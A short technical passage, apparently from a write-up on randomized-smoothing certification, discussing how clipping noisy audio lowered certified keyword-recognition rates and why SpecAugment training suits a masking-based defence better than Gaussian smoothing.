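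Clipping values to ±1 after adding noise lowered the share of certified keyword recordings from 92.25% to 80.05%. The certificate remains valid, but it applies to the classifier and the clipping together. The recordings had a typical amplitude of 1, so clipping also removed much of the original sound. The drop in certified recordings would probably be smaller with quieter audio.

SpecAugment does not prepare a model well for this defence, because training on masked blocks does little to help the model handle Gaussian noise. It would be better preparation for a defence that takes a vote over randomly masked copies of the input. That defence would need its own proof of robustness, since the formula for R applies only to added Gaussian noise.
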